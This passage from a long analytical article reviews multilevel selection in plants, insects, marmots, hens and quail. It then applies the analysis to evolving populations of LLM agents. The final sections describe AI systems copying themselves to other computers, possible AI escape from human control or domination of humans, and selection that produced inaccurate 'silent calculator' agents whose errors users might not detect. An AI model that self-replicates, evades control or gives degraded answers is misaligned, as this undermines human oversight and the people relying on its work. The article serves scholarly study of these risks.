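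The two experiments with clumps of 20 siblings used almost the same treatment but gave different group gradients. Donohue suggests that shifting sand may have spread the plants out in the second experiment, so that those at the edge of a clump grew in conditions more like those in the rows. In a separate analysis of the plants in the middle of those clumps, shorter, heavier neighbours were beneficial, as in 2003.

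The plants growing alone were a check on site effects. They hardly interacted, so a group gradient among them would have to come from something else, such as better sand. Neither of their group gradients was significant, but the standard error for group stem mass was 1.72, so the check could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the rows.

### Ants, flycatchers and beetles

Tsuji (1995), in *Reproductive conflicts and levels of selection in the ant Pristomyrmex pungens*, applied both contextual analysis and a partition of covariance to an ant. Marín and colleagues list this study and the 2003 sea rocket experiment among those in which the lower level mattered more. Including the sea rocket experiment is debatable because the individual and group gradients for stem mass were nearly equal in sibling clumps. In *Complex colony structure in social insects. II*, the lower level was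 itself a group. Ant colonies in Vermont spread over several nests for part of the year, and selection on fertility acted almost entirely on single nests rather than whole colonies.

Björklund and Gustafsson (2013), in *The importance of selection at the level of the pair*, studied the smallest possible group, using data on 5,276 breeding pairs of collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland from 1981 to 2005. They measured fitness as the number of a pair's offspring that bred the following year. Both parents have the same fitness by this measure, so contextual analysis has no variation within a pair to use. They instead defined pair-level selection as an interaction, in which the effect of one parent's age or wing length depends on the age or wing length of the other. In 1990, for example, long wings increased a male's success more if his partner's wings were also long.

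Of the four models compared, the one with these interactions was the best in five of the 25 years. It could not be ruled out in nine more. Björklund and Gustafsson describe those nine as years of probable pair-level selection, but failing to exclude a model is weak support for it. On average, the interactions accounted for 3.0% of the variation in fitness, compared with 6.2% for the direct effects of the traits. Eleven of the 100 possible interactions (four a year) were significant, and chance alone would make about five significant if every one were tested. As with the deer that benefited from warning only in company, an interaction cannot be assigned to either level alone.

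Studies of forked fungus beetles define a male's group as the beetles he interacts with. *Phenotypic Assortment Mediates The Effect Of Social Selection* found that large males in a wild population had higher fitness, but that males with large social partners had lower fitness. The second effect weakens selection for large size if large males mostly interact with each other, and strengthens it if they mostly interact with small males. *Phenotypic Assortment Changes The Landscape Of Selection* notes that the pattern of association can reinforce, reverse or erase the effect of social partners.

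*Multilevel Selection On Social Network Traits Differs Between Sexes* (Costello, Cook and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in captive beetle populations, selection acted on males' own social behaviour and on the social structure of females' groups. Well-connected males did better, while females did worse in well-connected groups. Both effects were stronger when resources were clumped, so the strength of selection at either level may change with the habitat.

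### Water striders in isolated pools

Omar Eldakar and Andrew Gallup controlled the make-up of groups in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*. They collected water striders from a creek in Pennsylvania, scored the males' aggression towards females in the laboratory, and divided 30 males among six pools that the insects could not leave. Average male aggression was low in three pools and high in the other three, but males varied within each pool. Every pool also had five females, matched for how often they had mated, and the same amount of food per adult.

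Over three weeks, the calm pools produced an estimated 102 adult offspring and the aggressive pools 32. The number of eggs fell faster in the aggressive pools, and fewer of the eggs hatched. Contextual analysis gave a slope of fitness of +0.393 on a male's own aggression and −0.485 on his pool's average. Both fitness and aggression are in standard deviations, so these slopes are not on the same scale as the sea rocket gradients.

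The group effect cancelled only about half of the individual advantage of aggression, so the larger group slope does not mean that selection was reducing aggression. A regression on a male's own aggression alone explained 3.6% of the variation in fitness, which implies a slope of +0.19 and a correlation of 0.42 between a male's aggression and his pool's average. The group effect therefore reduced the individual slope by 0.20 (0.485 × 0.42), leaving +0.19, which was too small to distinguish from zero with 30 males. A curve fitted better than a straight line, with fitness highest for moderately aggressive males.

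Part of the group slope also comes from how Eldakar and Gallup measured fitness. They multiplied a male's share of the matings in his pool by the number of offspring the pool produced. Aggressive rivals would reduce that share even if every pool were equally productive, as in soft selection. On the figures above, this effect accounts for about −0.16 of the −0.485 slope, and the lower output of aggressive pools accounts for the rest.

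Eldakar and Gallup also conclude that group selection became more important over the three weeks. But the group slope hardly changed (−0.507, −0.433 and −0.484), while the individual slope fell from 0.447 to 0.336. The significance tests treated the 30 males as independent, although there were only six pools and all the males in a pool shared its output. The difference in output between the two kinds of pool is better supported, because that test compared pools rather than individual males.

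### Nineteen years of marmot social life

Yellow-bellied marmots are large ground squirrels that hibernate for more than half the year. Philson and colleagues used records of 42,369 interactions between marmots at seven colony sites along a Colorado valley. Observers marked the animals with dye and noted friendly interactions, such as grooming, greeting and play, from April to June, before tall plants blocked their view.

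Marmots at the same site do not all share the same space, so the researchers had to identify the groups. Two marmots counted as associated if they used the same burrow, or if observers saw or trapped them at the same place within a day of each other. An algorithm then simulated a random walk along these associations and grouped marmots into sets that the walk seldom left. The algorithm put each marmot in one group a year, but the researchers also added each adult male to any other group containing a marmot he had interacted with. A male's own traits and fitness still came only from his original group. Groups averaged between seven and eight members. The article's introduction gives 172 groups and 723 marmots, while its methods section gives 180 and 1,294, perhaps because the second count includes some animals more than once.

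Shared space determined the groups, but the traits came from the friendly interactions within them. Each of four aspects of social life had an individual measure and a group measure:

| | Individual trait | Group trait |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Number of social partners | Share of possible relationships that exist |
| Closeness | How few links separate it from the others | How few links separate members on average |
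| Breakability | How firmly its relationships tie it into the group | How hard the group is to split in two |
| Clustering | Share of its partners that interact with each other | Share of connected trios in which all three interact |

Philson and colleagues fitted eight models, with separate ones for males and females and for yearlings and adults, because their lives differ so much. The models also included group size, body mass and whether the site was high or low in the valley. The next table shows which social traits had significant slopes before correction for multiple tests.

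| Marmots and fitness measure | Observations | Individual traits | Group traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult females, weaning any young | 363 | Fewer partners and greater closeness favoured, in one or both weaning models | None |
| Adult females, number weaned | 191 | As above | None |
| Adult females, surviving hibernation | 324 | None | Hard to split favoured, clustering disfavoured |
| Adult males, surviving hibernation | 109 | None | Closeness disfavoured |
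| Yearling males, surviving hibernation | 119 | None | Hard to split favoured |
| Yearling females, surviving hibernation | 209 | None | None |
| Adult females, surviving summer | 363 | None | None |
| Adult males, surviving summer | 138 | None | None |

The advantage of hard-to-split groups is plausible, since their marmots may be more likely to hibernate together and share heat. The lack of any effect in summer is more surprising, because predators cause 98% of summer deaths and protection from predators may be one reason marmots live in groups.

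Philson and colleagues report a mean gradient of 0.76 for individual traits and 1.03 for group traits, and conclude that selection on group structure is at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. The standard errors are 0.26 and 0.43, so the difference between the means could easily have arisen by chance. The averages also combine models of survival, weaning and litter size, whose slopes have different units. And because the researchers centred the individual traits within groups, the group slopes may include some individual effects.

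No model had significant slopes at both levels. Individual traits had significant slopes only for reproduction, and group traits only for surviving hibernation. Philson and colleagues describe selection at the two levels as opposed in adult females, but one effect is on reproduction and the other on survival, so they may not cancel out.

The eight models contain 52 slopes for social traits, because Philson and colleagues dropped the connectivity pair from six models where the traits were too closely correlated. Six of the 52 slopes were significant, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Some of the group results lost significance after correction for multiple tests, and that correction allowed for only eight comparisons. The models also accounted for repeated observations of the same marmot and for differences between years, but not for members of a group sharing the same group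 trait. This omission probably makes the group results look more certain than they are.

Earlier work on the same marmots gives further reason for caution. Philson and Blumstein (2022), in *Group social structure has limited impact on reproductive success*, found that females in more connected groups had lower reproductive success. That effect is absent from the newer analysis, either because the individual traits now account for it or because the sample was smaller. An earlier version of the newer analysis appears in Philson's dissertation, *Evolution of social position and structure* (2023), where a figure caption describes selection for more social partners, but the published article reports selection for fewer. The caption may have been wrong or the analysis may have changed. The discrepancy affects one of only two individual-level results.

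Philson and colleagues say that they identified selection but did not show that the marmots evolved in response, and that experiments are needed to establish causes.

### Comparing the studies

| Organism | Group | What researchers controlled | Individual and group effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewelweed | Plants within 25 cm | Nothing | Opposed for two of three fitness measures |
| Sea rocket, 2003 | Clump of 20 | Relatedness | Same direction for stem mass among siblings |
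| Sea rocket, 2004 | Four to 20 siblings | Spacing | Opposed in rows of eight |
| Fungus beetles, wild | Social partners | Nothing | Opposed for male size |
| Water striders, captive | Pool with five males | Males' aggression | Opposed |
| Marmots | One year's social group | Nothing | On different fitness measures |

In four of these six studies, individual-level and group-level selection acted in opposite directions in at least one case, though six studies are too few to estimate how common this is in nature. Competition between individuals can explain the opposition, because a trait that wins light or mates for its bearer takes them from others. *Plant cooperation* (Dudley 2015) describes this pattern in dense stands, where taller individuals do better but so do members of shorter groups. In the rows of sea rocket, both directions of selection on height were reversed, perhaps because light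 is plentiful on a beach.

Some of the opposition between the two slopes may also be an artefact of the method. Because an individual's trait and its group's average are usually correlated, a sample that overestimates one slope tends to underestimate the other. If both true slopes are near zero, chance will produce opposite signs more often than matching ones. This is most concerning in small studies, where the slope estimates are imprecise.

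Only the water strider experiment assigned individuals to groups according to the trait under study. In the sea rocket experiments, Donohue controlled which plants were neighbours or how closely they grew, but not how large they became. A clump might still have had heavy stems and many seeds because it stood in a good patch of sand. Donohue removed differences between planting sites from the fitness data and found similar results, but clumps at the same site stood 20 centimetres apart, so the sand could still have differed between them.

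The marmot study is more exposed to such site effects. Its models account for whether a site is high or low, but not for differences among the seven individual sites. Deep, dry burrows at a site might both improve winter survival and keep marmots together, which would make cohesive groups appear to protect their members. Dobson suggests using repeated measurements, where they exist, to compare selection gradients within and between individuals or shared environments. With 19 years of records, researchers could test whether the same site loses fewer marmots in winters when its groups are harder to split. If the association appeared only between sites, the burrows would be the more likely explanation.

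## From measured selection to evolutionary response

The slopes that Philson and colleagues estimated for marmots describe which animals survived and bred. Whether the next generation differs also depends on what the young inherit. In the deer examples, fawns inherited their parents' trait exactly, but real offspring usually resemble their parents only in part. If a farmer breeds from deer that average 4 kg above the mean weight, and their fawns grow up to be only 1 kg above it, the transmission term in the Price equation has cancelled three quarters of the change due to selection.

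Breeders predict such results from a trait's heritability, the fraction of its variance that comes from genetic effects that parents pass on. With a heritability of 0.25, the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 kg = 1 kg. If the heavy deer were heavier only because they had eaten better grass, heritability would be zero and the next generation would be no heavier.

Breeding from the heaviest deer can make the next generation lighter if deer affect one another's weight. This rule implies that it never does, because heritability cannot be negative. A deer that grows large by pushing others off the grass may pass on the habit, and its fawns may then weigh less because they grow up among other pushy deer. The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* describes a similar pattern in barley, where the varieties that yielded poorly in mixed plots had the highest yields when grown alone.

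### Direct and indirect genetic effects

In 1967 the geneticist Bruce Griffing gave each individual two inherited values. The direct genetic effect, A_D, is the effect of its genes on its own trait. The indirect genetic effect, A_S, is the effect of its genes on the trait of each groupmate. In a group of n, an individual's trait is

z = population mean + A_D + (sum of the groupmates' A_S) + e,

where e covers everything that is not inherited. An individual's own A_S is missing from this sum, because it appears only in the traits of the others. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007), in *Multilevel selection 1*, call the resulting heritable variation hidden, since the classical analysis misses it. They combine the two effects in the total breeding value,

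A_T = A_D + (n − 1)A_S,

which is an individual's whole inherited contribution to the population's mean. *Associative Effects* illustrates it with a group of four unrelated animals from a population with a mean of 20, ignoring e:

| Animal | Direct effect | Effect on each groupmate | Total breeding value | Own trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
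| 4 | −8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Animal 1 has the highest trait value and the lowest total breeding value. Crossing the two largest animals gives an expected mean of 19.5 in the next generation, which is below the present mean, while crossing the two smallest gives 20.5. Crossing animals 2 and 4 gives the highest expected mean, 21.5.

### Breeding from the best and getting worse

The same thing can happen in a whole population. Imagine that the farmer keeps unrelated deer in pens of four, and that weight has a direct variance of 1, an indirect variance of 0.3 and a covariance between the two effects of −0.4. Deer with genes for growing heavy therefore tend to make their penmates lighter. If the farmer breeds from the heaviest individuals, the change in mean weight is proportional to the covariance between a deer's weight and its total breeding value:

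Cov(z, A_T) = Var(A_D) + 3·Cov(A_D, A_S) = 1 + 3(−0.4) = −0.2.

The next generation is lighter. Its deer have better genes for their own growth, which contributes +1, but each lives with three penmates that are worse for its growth, which contributes −1.2.

If the farmer instead keeps or rejects whole pens by their total weight, the change is proportional to the variance of the total breeding value:

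Var(A_T) = 1 + 6(−0.4) + 9(0.3) = +1.3.

Direct effects now contribute −0.2 and indirect effects +1.5, so the deer become slightly worse at growing but much better for the growth of their groupmates. Selection on whole groups should never lower the mean as long as genetic effects add up, because a variance cannot be negative.

Only the signs of −0.2 and +1.3 can be compared directly. To get the size of each response, one has to divide the first figure by the standard deviation of individual weight and the second by that of pen weight, because these are what the farmer selects on. If e has a variance of 2.1 and is uncorrelated between penmates, individual weights have a variance of 4. For each standard deviation by which the chosen parents exceed the average, individual selection then lowers mean weight by 0.10 kg and pen selection raises it by 0.35 kg. Ordinary heritability, 1/4 here, would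 predict a gain of 0.50 kg from individual selection.

Pen selection outperforms individual selection only because of indirect effects. Without them, its response in pens of n animals would be 1/√n of the response to individual selection (half in pens of four, a fifth in pens of 25), because good and bad animals in the same pen average out.

Group size can also change the sign of the response. In pens of three, the same variances would give 1 + 2(−0.4) = +0.2 for individual selection, provided that a deer affects each penmate as much as before. But if a deer takes a fixed total amount of food from its penmates, each loses more when there are fewer of them, and the figure stays at −0.2. An alarm call is more like the first case, since extra listeners don't make it less useful to the rest.

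### Relatedness and the weight on group performance

A breeder can use both kinds of information by giving each animal a score, I, equal to its own trait plus g times the sum of its groupmates' traits. A weight of g = 0 means individual selection and g = 1 means selection on whole groups. If the chosen parents' scores average i standard deviations above the mean, the response is

Response = i·Cov(I, A_T)/SD(I).

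For groupmates with relatedness r, Bijma and colleagues derived the covariance as

Cov(I, A_T) = [g + r + (n − 2)gr]·Var(A_T) + (1 − g)(1 − r)·[Var(A_D) + (n − 1)·Cov(A_D, A_S)].

The second part is the association between an animal's own trait and its total breeding value when its groupmates are unrelated, which is −0.2 in the deer example. It disappears if the breeder selects only on groups (g = 1) or if groupmates are clones (r = 1). The first part adds the whole variance of total breeding values, including the indirect effects, and is zero if g and r are both zero. Relatedness helps because a deer raised with its sisters, which share some of its genes, experiences some of the effects that its own genes have on others. Its weight therefore partly indicates how it affects its penmates.

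Exchanging g and r leaves this covariance unchanged, but not the response, because the standard deviation of the score changes. For the deer, the expected change in mean weight per standard deviation of selection, in kilograms, is:

| Penmates | Heaviest in each pen | Heaviest overall | Heaviest pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Half-siblings | −0.24 | +0.09 | +0.54 |
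| Full siblings | −0.17 | +0.29 | +0.70 |

Choosing the heaviest deer in each pen is soft selection, because every pen supplies the same number of parents. It corresponds to g = −1/3 and gives the worst result, because light penmates improve a deer's chance of being chosen.

*Associative Effects* applies the theory to estimates for the weight of Japanese quail kept 16 to a cage. The direct variance was 33.7 and the covariance between direct and indirect effects was −5.5, so individual selection among unrelated birds gives 33.7 + 15(−5.5) = −48.8 and should make the quail lighter. With two half-sibling families in each cage, the result is +21.6. The indirect variance was only 2.87, but it is multiplied by 15², or 225, in the variance of the total breeding value.

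A later experiment, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, found such a difference. Body weight at 43 days rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection when the birds lived with kin, and by 0.13 grams, not distinguishable from zero, when they lived in random groups. The breeding program also gave groupmates' body weights an effective g of 0.23 in the kin groups and zero in the random ones, so the result reflects both relatedness and the emphasis on group performance.

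### Selecting cages of hens and populations of beetles

Laying hens in shared cages sometimes injure or kill one another, so choosing the best individual layers may favour aggression. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected them as a group. An unselected control line lived in one-bird cages. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was close to the rate in one-bird cages, according to *Associative Effects*. Egg production also rose.

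Since the control hens lived alone, better conditions in the shared cages could have caused some of the fall in mortality. In a companion article, Craig and Muir (1996) made a fairer comparison after seven generations by housing selected, control and commercial hens, all with intact beaks, in both single cages and cages of twelve. The selected hens had fewer pecking injuries than the controls. However, the hens in Muir's cages were relatives, as in the quail experiment, so the results do not separate the effect of selecting groups from that of housing kin together.

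In the 1970s, Wade selected flour beetles for population size, a trait that only a group can have. He founded 48 populations with 16 beetles each and counted them after 37 days. To select for large populations, he took as many sets of 16 founders as possible from the largest population, then from the next largest, until he had 48 new populations. In the control line, the founders came from populations picked at random. After nine rounds of selection, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Selection for large populations also reduced cannibalism, which shrinks the group even though it may feed the cannibal.

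Goodnight lists twelve sets of laboratory studies of group selection, all with a significant response, and says the responses were larger than classical models would suggest. One reason is that in those models the survivors of all groups mix before forming new groups, whereas each of Wade's new populations came from a single old one. Differences between populations could therefore build up over the generations, and groupmates would become more closely related.

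Another reason is that genetic effects aren't always additive. Goodnight selected whole communities of two flour beetle species for population size or for emigration rate. The differences between selected lines vanished when the species were separated. Pairing a selected strain with an unselected strain of the other species restored the response in emigration but not the response in population size, apparently because the latter depended on the particular combination of strains. The total breeding value doesn't include the effects of such combinations.

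In Goodnight's experiment with the plant *Arabidopsis*, individual selection for larger leaf area reduced leaf area, while group selection increased it. The experiment confirms that a trait can evolve in the opposite direction to individual selection, but the experimenters chose which groups would reproduce. In wild populations, researchers have to measure how strongly fitness depends on the group.

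### Social selection gradients

Wolf, Brodie and Moore (1999), in *Interacting Phenotypes and the Evolutionary Process. II*, propose measuring that dependence separately from the genetics. They use the neighbour regression, but with relative fitness (fitness divided by its mean). The slope on an individual's own trait is then the natural selection gradient, β_N, and the slope on its partners' mean trait, X, is the social selection gradient, β_S. In Population 1, the gradients are −0.5/7 = −0.07 and 4.5/7 = 0.64. These gradients convert to contextual slopes in the same way as the neighbour slopes.

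A social gradient (β_S) relates a partner's trait to an individual's fitness, whereas an indirect genetic effect relates a partner's genes to an individual's trait. Wolf and colleagues call a non-zero β_S only an opportunity for social selection, because social selection also requires partners' traits to be correlated. Indirect genetic effects can produce that correlation, and so can behaviour that changes in response to partners.

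To predict the next generation, one can put the regression into the covariance between relative fitness and total breeding value:

Response = β_N·Cov(z, A_T) + β_S·Cov(X, A_T).

For the unrelated deer in pens of four, this gives −0.2β_N + 0.5β_S. The 0.5 arises because a deer's genes affect its penmates' weight (−0.4 + 3 × 0.3). The change within a generation is Cov(w, z) = 4β_N − 0.2β_S, where w is relative fitness. With these values, each gradient shifts the next generation in the opposite direction to the change it causes among the parents. A biologist who assumes that offspring inherit the parents' change could therefore predict the wrong direction of evolution, even after measuring both gradients correctly.

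Goodnight argues that the evolution of altruism depends on the ratio of group-level to individual-level heritability. This ratio can exceed one, so altruism can spread even when selection against it among individuals is stronger than selection for it among groups.

### How large indirect effects are

Estimates of total heritable variance from farming and forestry vary widely. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* compares ordinary heritability with the variance of total breeding values divided by the trait variance. For trunk diameter in a eucalyptus, heritability was 0.34 to 0.42 but the total figure was only 0.05 to 0.08, because trees with genes for thick trunks suppressed their neighbours. For growth in feedlot cattle, heritability was 0.06 and the total figure was 2.01. The total figure can exceed one because a total breeding value includes an animal's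 effects on all its penmates, which the trait variance does not count in the same way.

Reversals are probably not typical. *Indirect genetic effects increase the heritable variation available to selection* (Santostefano, Moiron and colleagues, 2024) combined 180 estimates from 47 studies of 21 species. The average correlation between direct and indirect effects was +0.26, though not significantly different from zero, whereas the deer example assumes about −0.73. The genes of one social partner explained only 3% of the variation in a trait on average, but including indirect effects raised heritable variation from 27% to 45% of the total. Indirect effects were largest for behaviour.

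Measuring indirect genetic effects takes a lot of data. The simulations in *Towards assessing indirect genetic effects in dairy cattle* gave accurate estimates with 10,000 cows and tracking data on which cows spent time together, but estimation was harder when the effects were small, especially in herds of 50. Nobody yet knows how large the effects are in real dairy cows.

In *Indirect genetic effects among neighbors promote cooperation and accelerate adaptation*, Martin, Beheim and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in human fertility. They studied 6,218 births to 1,669 Tsimane women in Bolivia, who live by foraging and small-scale farming. For 501 of the women, they also knew which other mothers lived within 50 metres. Women with a heritable tendency towards higher fertility also tended to raise their neighbours' fertility. Martin and colleagues estimate that this makes adaptation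 about five times faster than direct effects alone would, with a 90% credible interval of 2.4 to 11.3.

The factor of five is large partly because the direct effects are small. The expected genetic gain in fertility over the study's average observation period of nine years was about 1.5%, compared with 0.3% without the neighbours' effects. These figures are predictions from the estimated variances, not observed changes. The model also estimates a woman's indirect effect from the direct effect of her genes on her own fertility, so it would not detect genes that help neighbours have children without affecting her own number. The estimated relationship also varied between communities, and in some it was negative, with the more fertile women lowering their neighbours' fertility.

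## Claims and experiments on evolving populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that people or other programs can copy, rewrite or delete. Developers can copy a prompt word for word, whereas young marmots inherit their parents' behaviour only in part. If developers drop agents that perform badly and copy the prompts of those that perform well, selection changes the mix of agents, whether or not anyone intended it. Several researchers have warned that such a process could escape human control. Most of their warnings concern selection among AI systems, and only a few concern selection among collectives.

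### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success in an open environment determines which are copied. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

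The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. He first made the case with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), and answered the new warning in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and a shorter published commentary. He argues that companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient, helpful systems, so selection should make AI more docile, as it did dogs. AI would evolve selfishness, he argues, only if it went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

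The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses an LLM to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. Many models are also free to download and alter. Müller and colleagues compare this to ecology, because many users select for different things, while Boudry compares it to dog breeding, which never had a central plan either. Boudry seems right that people still choose in both cases, but breeders can also produce traits that none of them wanted.

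Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about whether breeding would keep AI under control. They argue that farmers select animals for traits such as milk production, which don't affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry replies that chess computers became far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers, though they concede that evolution did not produce this ability. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on behaviour and appearance, without knowing about genes. That comparison offers limited reassurance, since the harm one badly bred dog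 can do is limited. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

The Price equation does not depend on who or what does the selecting. If fast deer leave more fawns, the covariance between speed and number of fawns is the same whether wolves catch the slow deer or a farmer culls them. Boudry notes that both breeding and blind evolution meet Lewontin's basic conditions for selection. The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is therefore about control, and is separate from the question of which level selection acts on. Muir selected whole cages of hens for breeding, so a human was selecting among groups. Frank describes machine-learning methods that deliberately do something similar by dividing a population of candidate solutions into groups.

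In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry describes the possible "new major transition in evolution" in the subtitle of *Evolvable AI* as one in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans. Selection among individual AI systems could bring that about without any selection among groups, although biologists often use "major transition" for events in which separate individuals combined into a new one, as when single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI companies will favour selfish AIs, which could also happen without selection among groups. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation at a single level to show that average fitness is certain to rise only when mutation is very rare.

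Paul Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Even if people depended on their AI systems, humans and AI would form such a unit only if some combinations of human and AI did better than others as wholes and their successors inherited the difference.

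Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving. Regulators would check whether agents can create new copies, whether prompts and memories persist, what makes the copies vary, what selects among them and what outside resources the agents can reach. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and other parts. These records would help to test claims about selection among agents, but testing a claim like Rainey's would also require records of which agents and people worked together, and Rana and Singh do not explicitly request those.

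### Prompts that spread in a simulated market

Experiments on selection among LLM agents largely began with Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in 2024. In a game, their agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. After each of ten generations, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. These populations did not compete with one another, so the differences between them did not result from selection between groups. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that cooperation changed because of how new agents rewrote the advice, regardless of which agents survived.

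*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition without selection to deal with that problem. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

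One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote. An agent therefore broke even if it was right 80% of the time in the first market, or if it used 100 tokens per answer in the second. When an agent went bankrupt, the program deleted it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the same Claude model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. The agents had no information about the payment rules or their own results, so they could not adapt on purpose.

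In the condition without selection, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Each condition had ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
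| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The rise from 38% to 67% without selection was not significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117). But a real tendency for rewriting to make prompts more careful could easily go undetected in ten runs, so a comparison with the first round alone might exaggerate the effect of fines. Accuracy was still higher under fines than in the final round without selection (p = 0.041), and much lower when tokens cost money (p = 0.005). Rewriting also had less opportunity to raise accuracy under fines, since only 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt. Agents that paid for tokens used significantly fewer than agents in the condition without selection, but agents that faced fines did not use significantly more. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection.

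Selection for short answers in the token market lowered accuracy, although no one rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote out their working were more often right. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 prompts. Some of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator". People had set the rules, so this was domestication in Boudry's sense, yet it produced agents that no customer would want. A customer who checked the sums would soon have noticed the errors, but people often use AI for work that they cannot easily check.

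Pilgrim and colleagues describe the process as collective optimisation above the level of the individual agent. That is accurate if it means that selection changed the population while no agent was trying to improve. But selection did not act on groups, because the design had lineages and no groups. In the token market, descendants of the leading founder made up 93% of the final agents on average, and in eight of the ten runs all the agents descended from one founder. Treating each founder's descendants as a group would probably give a large between-group term in the Price equation. But an agent's balance depended only on its own answers, so the success of a lineage was a by-product of its members' success, just as a herd of deer can be fast only because each deer is fast.

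### Imitation in small and large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied agents whose payoffs depended on their group. They asked three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into code. For half the strategies, they gave the models a "Collective" instruction, such as to be altruistic, and for the other half a "Selfish" one.

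In the public goods game, the program doubled all contributions and divided the result equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common resource game, players who harvested too much reduced what was left for later rounds.

The simulations had 512 agents, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each agent played four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups. It then compared its payoff with another random agent's, and was more likely to copy that agent's model and attitude if that agent had done better. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

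| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the Collective share high in small groups in the public goods and common resource games. A group of four is more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of Collective agents, and if such groups do very well, others will copy their members. Willis and colleagues infer this from the outcomes and do not divide the change in the Collective share between levels.

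Such a division is easy to work out for a simplified public goods game. If z is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that does not, the payoff in each round is 1 − z + 2Z. This rule has the same form as the one for the warning deer, with b1 = −1 and b2 = 2. Suppose half the agents always contribute and half never do. In random groups of four, the between-group term of the Price equation is about +0.06 and the within-group term about −0.19. In groups of 64, the between-group term is below 0.004 and the within-group term is about −0.25. Selection between groups is stronger in the smaller groups, but contributing still declines at both sizes. By Hamilton's rule, it would spread only if more than half the variance lay between groups, and in random groups of four about a quarter does.

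The real strategies were more flexible, and many Collective ones contributed as long as enough others had done so in the previous round. An agent's contribution might therefore lead the others in a group of four to keep contributing, which would benefit the agent itself, but one contribution would make little difference in a group of 64. This could help explain the effect of group size even if all-Collective groups were unimportant.

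The effect on attitudes is also smaller than it looks. Random mutation in the simulation switched agents from Collective to Selfish as often as the reverse, so without selection the Collective share would average 50%. Even in groups of four, the share was below 50% in the public goods and collective risk games. It was slightly above 50% in the common resource game, but 84% of the agents in that game used Gemini, and these were split almost equally between the two attitudes. Selection in that game mainly favoured Gemini, whose strategies worked well in small groups whichever instruction it had received.

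Willis and colleagues suggest that averaging payoffs over more games should weaken group selection, because lucky and unlucky groupings cancel out. But the number of games made little difference to their results, which is some evidence against their explanation. The strength of selection did affect them, though larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes in every version.

### One table or many

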